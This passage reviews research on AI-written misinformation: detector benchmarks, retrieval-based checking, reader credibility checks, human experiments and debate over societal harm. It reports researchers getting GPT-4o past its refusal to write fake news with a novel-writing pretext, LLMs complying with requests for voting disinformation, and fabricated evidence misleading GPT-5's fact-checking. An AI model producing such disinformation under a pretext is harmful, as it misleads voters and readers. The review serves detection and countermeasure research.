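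Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Be Fake*, built a set of 6,798 AI-written false articles, most of them drafted by GPT-5 mini. They started from claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated. Some articles are entirely false, while others alter a detail of true facts or place them in the wrong context. A second model then revised the drafts to imitate how people polish AI text before publishing it.

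The table shows the recall of three LLMs on four kinds of article, for the half of the benchmark in which each draft was revised repeatedly.

| Detector | Invented from a topic | Built around a false claim | True facts with small alterations | True claim in the wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 29% | 2% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, no reasoning | 73% | 87% | 49% | 50% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 67% | 88% | 52% | 47% |
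| Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | 82% | 92% | 55% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, medium reasoning | 92% | 95% | 66% | 66% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, missed nearly all the articles that mixed truth with falsehood. Gemini 3 Flash caught about two-thirds of them and more than nine in ten of the wholly false articles. The test used a version of GPT-5.1 from November 2025, so newer, stronger models may do better.

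Wang and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning helps, but their results support this only for Gemini, which improved on every kind of article. GPT-5.1 improved on some and got worse on others. Both models did markedly worse on COVID-19 and public health, the subject of *Synthetic Lies*, than on AI and technology.

Mixing truth with falsehood was already a theme among CT-BERT's 27 misses, and it remains the hardest case. But references to authority have a different effect here. Articles were easier to catch when the revising model had added invented quotations or citations than when it had added true facts. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the detector can check a fabricated authority. CT-BERT, which does not look anything up, may instead have treated the mention of an authority as a sign of reliability.

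The benchmark has no true articles, so its figures again measure only recall, and a model that tends to label everything false would score well. It also has no human-written misinformation, so it cannot show whether AI-written misinformation is harder to catch. When the researchers reviewed a sample of 480 drafts, they found 17 that corrected the false statement, 7 that admitted to being fiction and 7 refusals. They filtered such texts out of the whole set, whereas *Synthetic Lies* left them in. Another 18 drafts in the sample could not be confirmed as true or false, so some articles of that kind probably remain.

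### Checking claims against documents

In *RADAR*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much evidence helps a detector. Their detector compares a news article with the three most similar passages from a collection of about 811,000 other articles. They trained it over five rounds against an LLM that rewrote real news with altered facts and used feedback from each round to make the next rewrites harder to catch.

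They report ROC-AUC, the chance that the detector rates a randomly chosen true article as more likely to be real than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 50%. Because the score compares true articles with false ones, a detector cannot raise it by flagging everything.

Without retrieved passages, the detector scored between 60% and 68%, depending on which LLM had written the false articles in training. With them, it scored 74% to 76%. The passages also raised its scores on false articles from GPT-5.3 Instant, a model not used in its training, from about 61% to just over 69%. Even with the passages, it ranked a false article above a true one in 24% to 31% of comparisons.

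The gain depended on finding relevant documents. Retrieved passages made no difference when they shared little wording with the article (60.9% either way), but added 9 to 11 points when the overlap was moderate or high. Moderate overlap helped about as much as near-copies, so the detector was not just looking up the original story. But an evidence-based detector is little help with a local rumour or a breaking story that no outlet has covered yet.

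Ma and colleagues trained the detector on real news articles and AI-written false ones, the same combination that biased Su's detectors toward labeling AI text as false. They did not report testing it on accurate news paraphrased by an AI, so its false alarm rate on such articles is unknown. Its modest scores without retrieval suggest that AI style was a much weaker clue to falsehood in their data than in Su's.

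Fabricated evidence can mislead a model that is checking claims. In one experiment in *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 correctly judged 96% of a set of false claims when it was shown no fabricated evidence. Its accuracy fell to 64% after the first round of evidence that the researchers had fabricated to support the claims, and to 59% after the second. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends scoring the quality of the retrieved documents separately from the final verdict, since a planted document may change the verdict in one case but not in another.

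Cost is a further obstacle. In *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had seven LLMs write misleading articles and used an AI agent with web search to check the claims. Checking cost between 3 and 169 times as much as writing. Some articles attributed invented claims to real institutions and government agencies, and the agent could not settle those claims without expert advice or non-public data.

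## Whether AI-written misinformation passes credibility checks and misleads readers

When software cannot determine whether a claim is true, readers have to judge it themselves. Journalists, scholars and government agencies have published guidelines for doing this, and Zhou and colleagues examined whether one of these guidelines still helps when an LLM has written the text.

### The checklist

The guideline comes from *Blur* (2011), a book by the American journalists Bill Kovach and Tom Rosenstiel. They argue that journalists no longer control what reaches the public, so readers have to do some of the checking that newsrooms used to do. Readers should ask of any text:

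- who or what its sources are, and why anyone should believe them;
- what evidence it presents, and how somebody tested that evidence;
- what else might explain the facts.

Zhou and colleagues turned these questions into a credibility checklist of twelve yes-or-no items, such as whether a text cites a source or offers statistics. They applied it to 120 pairs of human-written and AI-written texts, half of them news and half posts. Two researchers coded the same 15 pairs, discussed their disagreements and coded another 15, by which point their agreement had reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.96. They then split the remaining 90 pairs.

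The table shows the percentage of texts with each feature, for seven of the twelve items.

| Feature | All: human | All: AI | News: human | News: AI | Posts: human | Posts: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cites a source | 36% | 43% | 40% | 57% | 32% | 30% |
| Gives the source's credentials | 14% | 28% | 12% | 38% | 17% | 18% |
| Expert or research testimony | 13% | 26% | 7% | 32% | 18% | 20% |
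| Statistics | 5% | 14% | 2% | 15% | 8% | 13% |
| Acknowledges alternatives or uncertainty | 1% | 19% | 2% | 23% | 0% | 15% |
| Presents different standpoints | 2% | 12% | 2% | 13% | 2% | 10% |
| Assertive wording | 11% | 32% | 10% | 22% | 12% | 42% |

The AI-written texts had these features more often than the human-written ones, but the typical AI-written text still lacked most of them. Rejecting every text that cited no source would have excluded 57% of the AI-written texts and 64% of the human-written ones.

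GPT-3 was only slightly more likely than people to cite a source, and that difference could be due to chance. But it was twice as likely to give the source's credentials. One of its texts cites a study "published in the journal Nature" with data from more than 25,000 people in 25 countries.

GPT-3 appealed to authority more often than the human writers did, but almost only in news. It gave a source's credentials in 38% of its news items, compared with 12% of the human originals. In posts the figures were 18% and 17%, a difference of one text. Length cannot explain the contrast, because across the whole dataset GPT-3's posts were slightly longer than its news items. The prompts did not supply the extra credentials either, since they included only evidence from the human originals. GPT-3 had probably learned that news stories name studies and officials, and followed the convention.

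In posts, GPT-3 instead sounded more certain than people did. Assertive wording, which includes instructions with "should" or "must", appeared in 42% of its posts and 12% of the human ones. The checklist would count against such AI-written posts, because a reader looking for other explanations has reason to distrust a post that allows for none.

The rise in acknowledged alternatives, from one text to 23, is less impressive than it looks. Some of it may come from outputs in which GPT-3 corrected the story, and longer texts have more room for a caveat. Texts could also meet this criterion easily. One of the paper's examples calls a precaution "just one of the many ways" to protect yourself from the virus, which mentions other precautions without casting doubt on this one.

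### Looking the source up

The coding scheme gave a text credit for describing its source's credentials, whether or not the source was trustworthy, and for mentioning an attempt to verify the evidence, whatever the result. A text citing an invented study in *Nature* would therefore score as well as one citing a real study.

Kovach and Rosenstiel's own questions are harder to satisfy. To answer why anyone should believe a source, a reader has to find out something about it, and a reader who searches for the *Nature* study and finds nothing has good reason to doubt the story. So the results count much more against a quick version of the guideline, in which readers tick off features on the page, than against the original. Zhou and colleagues also direct their criticism at "checklist-type guidelines". They recommend that readers reflect on their own biases and learn what AI can do, though looking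 up the source is a more direct remedy.

Checking a story by searching for it works less well when most of the story is true. For *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) had GPT-4o alter ten real articles about South Africa. GPT-4o refused direct requests for fake news, so the researchers said they needed ideas for a novel. One original article reports a police commissioner's accusations against the police minister. The altered version keeps the accusations but adds unnamed "senior government insiders" who blame them on a personal grudge. Anyone who searched for the story would find most of it confirmed.

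The 89 participants, 56 of them South African, said which features they had relied on for each article. South Africans named double-checking with other news almost as often for incorrect judgements (12.9%) as for correct ones (14.5%). The rates for expert opinions were also similar (4.2% and 3.9%), and participants named quotes from identified sources more often when they were wrong (10.6%) than when they were right (7.4%). These are self-reports from a small survey, but they provide no evidence that noticing sources and quotes helped.

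### Early experiments with readers

No readers took part in *Synthetic Lies*, so any effect on them is an inference that experiments have to test.

For *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) showed 697 people true and false tweets on subjects such as vaccine safety and climate change. GPT-3 wrote some of the tweets, and Twitter users wrote the rest. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants were slightly worse at recognising false tweets by GPT-3 (scoring 0.89) than false tweets by people (0.92). Such a gap would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0032), but it is small, and participants did well on both kinds.

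Chen and Shu found a much larger difference with far fewer people. They recruited ten evaluators through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and asked them to label news items factual or nonfactual, going only by their own impressions. The evaluators spotted 40.7% of the human-written false items, compared with 38.4% of ChatGPT's paraphrases, 24.2% of its rewrites in a more serious tone and 21.4% of the articles it expanded from a sentence. All ten did worse on the expansions than on the human-written items, and nine did worse on the rewrites. On the paraphrases, six did worse and four did better.

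The evaluators believed most of the human-written falsehoods and even more of the AI-written ones. But every item in the comparison was false, as in Chen and Shu's tests of detectors, so the result does not show that the evaluators were worse at telling true from false when the text was AI-written.

### Is it true, and did a machine write it?

Readers can fail to recognise AI text without being misled by its claims, but people often treat evidence of that failure as evidence of deception. Williams and colleagues asked 2,340 people to judge whether a human or an LLM had written content for an election disinformation campaign. Content from most models released since 2022 passed as human more than half the time. This result matters to anyone running fake accounts, but it does not show that participants believed the claims.

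Readers can also accept the claims in a text they know a machine wrote. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 US adults. Some participants read a misleading ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The byline named either ChatGPT or a fictitious "Alex Kennedy". Both groups agreed with the theory more than people who had read a harmless article, and the byline made no significant difference.

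Labelling text as AI-generated can also do harm. Spearing and colleagues cite experiments in which people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labelled as AI-generated, whether or not the headlines were true. Zhou and colleagues suggest carefully flagging AI-generated misinformation so that readers learn to recognise it. Flagging all AI text, however, would also lower trust in accurate text.

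In *Interrupting the Chain* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 504 participants rated short news texts on two scales, one from human to machine and the other from real to fake. They correctly judged 75.1% of the false AI-written texts to be fake, but only 65.8% of the true ones to be real. This amounts to a recall of 75% and a false alarm rate of 34%, which is well above chance. They correctly judged the authorship of 58.6% of the false AI-written texts and 44.6% of the true ones, which is close to chance.

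People who know they are looking for fake news may call more texts fake, which raises their score on false texts and lowers it on true ones, so the better score on false texts does not show that AI writes unconvincing falsehoods. Accuracy at spotting fake news fell from 71.2% over the first ten texts to 60.9% over the 21st to 30th, a sign of some fatigue that a single average does not show. The newest model in the study was GPT-4o, from 2024.

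### Experiments that find no AI advantage

*Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (Song, Suau and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct comparison of trust in AI-written and human-written misinformation. In June 2023, 1,601 people in Spain and the UK each read one short article on each of three false stories: that electric cars emit harmful radiation, that the British government had changed its registry to fit a new dictionary definition of "woman", and that the COVID-19 vaccine created a new blood type. ChatGPT wrote half of the articles and people wrote the other half. The researchers conclude that authorship made no significant difference to trust.

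However, in a separate analysis of clickbait headlines and abusive language, participants trusted ChatGPT's articles more, by 0.35 points on a scale of seven or eight points (the paper gives both figures).

Some of the articles supported the falsehood, some took no position and some opposed it, such as one headlined "The COVID-19 vaccine does not alter blood type". ChatGPT's advantage was clearest in articles opposing the vaccine story, where higher trust is a good thing. In articles supporting the false stories, ChatGPT's estimated advantage was 0.2 to 0.4 points on all three subjects, but the paper does not test that difference separately.

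Readers in the South African study were poor at telling GPT-4o's altered articles from real journalism. On a scale from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true), the altered articles averaged 3.37 and the real ones 3.27. Schlippe and colleagues stress that South Africans recognised true articles better than other participants did but recognised fake ones less well. However, South Africans gave higher ratings to both kinds of article, which would explain both differences, and both groups rated the altered articles slightly above the real ones. The study included no false articles written by people, so it cannot compare AI with human misinformation.

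*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), an earlier paper from the platform behind *Interrupting the Chain*, also reports no clear difference between human and AI text in people's judgements of authenticity. This is weak evidence because about 98% of the texts were AI-written, which leaves very few human ones for comparison. The paper also reports 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants, but says each participant gave at least five, which would require more than 5,000.

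Older results also conflict. Williams and colleagues cite one experiment in which people trusted AI-written articles more than human-written disinformation, and another in which people judged AI-written fake news less accurate than human-written fake news. If AI-written misinformation has a general advantage with readers, it is too small or too dependent on the material to appear consistently.

### Detail, emotion or authority

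*Synthetic Lies* suggests several features that might make AI text persuasive, including added detail, stronger emotion and appeals to authority. To find out which of them work, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time in the same false claim. None of these experiments did that for detail, and the evidence on emotion and appeals to authority is indirect.

Song and colleagues added signs of authority, either expert quotes or data, to some of the articles that took no position. Trust rose by 0.26 points, a result on the border of statistical significance (p = .05), and the increase did not differ significantly between human and AI articles. These articles did not assert the false story. One, for example, reported that the EU was investigating whether electric cars emit harmful radiation. Expert quotes or data may make a noncommittal article seem more reliable without making anyone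 believe a falsehood.

Spearing and colleagues used a plainly one-sided article in their first experiment and one full of invented experts and statistics in their second. The second article moved opinion somewhat more. This only hints that fabricated authority makes misinformation more persuasive, because the two articles also differed in length and content, as did the harmless articles used for comparison.

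A calm style seems more likely than an emotional one to make AI text convincing. In Song's experiment, clickbait headlines lowered trust by 0.46 points and abusive phrases lowered it by 0.30. The separate effect of emotional language is unknown because it varied only together with the article's position. Chen and Shu asked ChatGPT for "serious, calm and informative" rewrites, and their evaluators believed far more of these than of the originals. However, ChatGPT may have changed more than the tone, and the evaluators did not see the original and rewritten versions of the same items.

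### Warnings and corrections

If readers cannot rely on style or credentials, somebody could warn them in advance or correct the text afterwards. Spearing and colleagues tried both.

In their first experiment, some participants read a warning before the article that AI can reproduce human biases and make things up. The warning lowered their general trust in AI-generated information, but the article influenced them as much as it influenced people who had read no warning. ChatGPT's standard disclaimer, that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information, had no measurable effect either.

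The second experiment added a 77-word correction after the article. The correction said that fact-checking had found some of the article's arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. This modestly reduced the article's influence (0.36 standard deviations). A longer warning had a smaller effect (0.25) that could have been due to chance, and the difference between the two effects was not significant. When participants received both, the researchers could no longer detect any influence from the article.

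Spearing and colleagues suggest that the warned readers were more suspicious but did not know enough economics to see what was wrong with the arguments. The checklist has the same weakness as the warning, because a reader who knows that AI invents experts may still be unable to tell whether a particular expert exists or whether the claim is false. A correction supplies some of the missing knowledge, but somebody has to write it and it has to reach the people who read the original.

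### Whether better-written falsehoods do more harm

Even if AI made misinformation more convincing, the effect on society could be small. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI are overblown. People already have access to more misinformation than they want, and most see very little of it because they get their news from a few mainstream outlets. Most misinformation is consumed by a small, very active group who tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and who seek out stories that support what they already think. Better-written misinformation would make little difference to them, and most other people would never see it.

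They also point out that AI can improve reliable news, which people consume far more than misinformation. They therefore calculate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to tip the balance toward misinformation. Producers of misinformation could have made their work look more professional long ago. If they did not, it may be because a polished style conflicts with other aims, such as seeming authentic.

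This is a strong argument against expecting a general collapse of public knowledge, but a weaker one against concern about targeted falsehoods. A false polling date sent to one district can stop people from voting without changing their overall news consumption. Williams and colleagues asked 13 LLMs to write local voting disinformation and false claims about British MPs, and most of the models broadly complied.

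LLMs could also make misinformation cheaper to produce. During the 2016 US election, a Russian operation with a staff of 400 published almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at its height. A much smaller group could do the same with an LLM that only matched human writers. *Misinformation reloaded?* anticipates this objection, arguing that the bottleneck is reaching people, not producing text. But such operations try to reach people partly through profiles, posts and replies that make a story look popular, and LLMs can write those too.

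Evidence from outside the laboratory shows that producers have adopted AI. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI-generated articles rose by 57% on mainstream news sites and 474% on disinformation sites between January 2022 and May 2023. Supply therefore increased greatly, but Simon, Altay and Mercier's argument is about demand, and this estimate does not show how many people read or believed the articles.

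They acknowledge that their evidence comes mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that AI could do more harm elsewhere. Williams and colleagues mention an influence network in Rwanda that has already used AI to support the ruling party.
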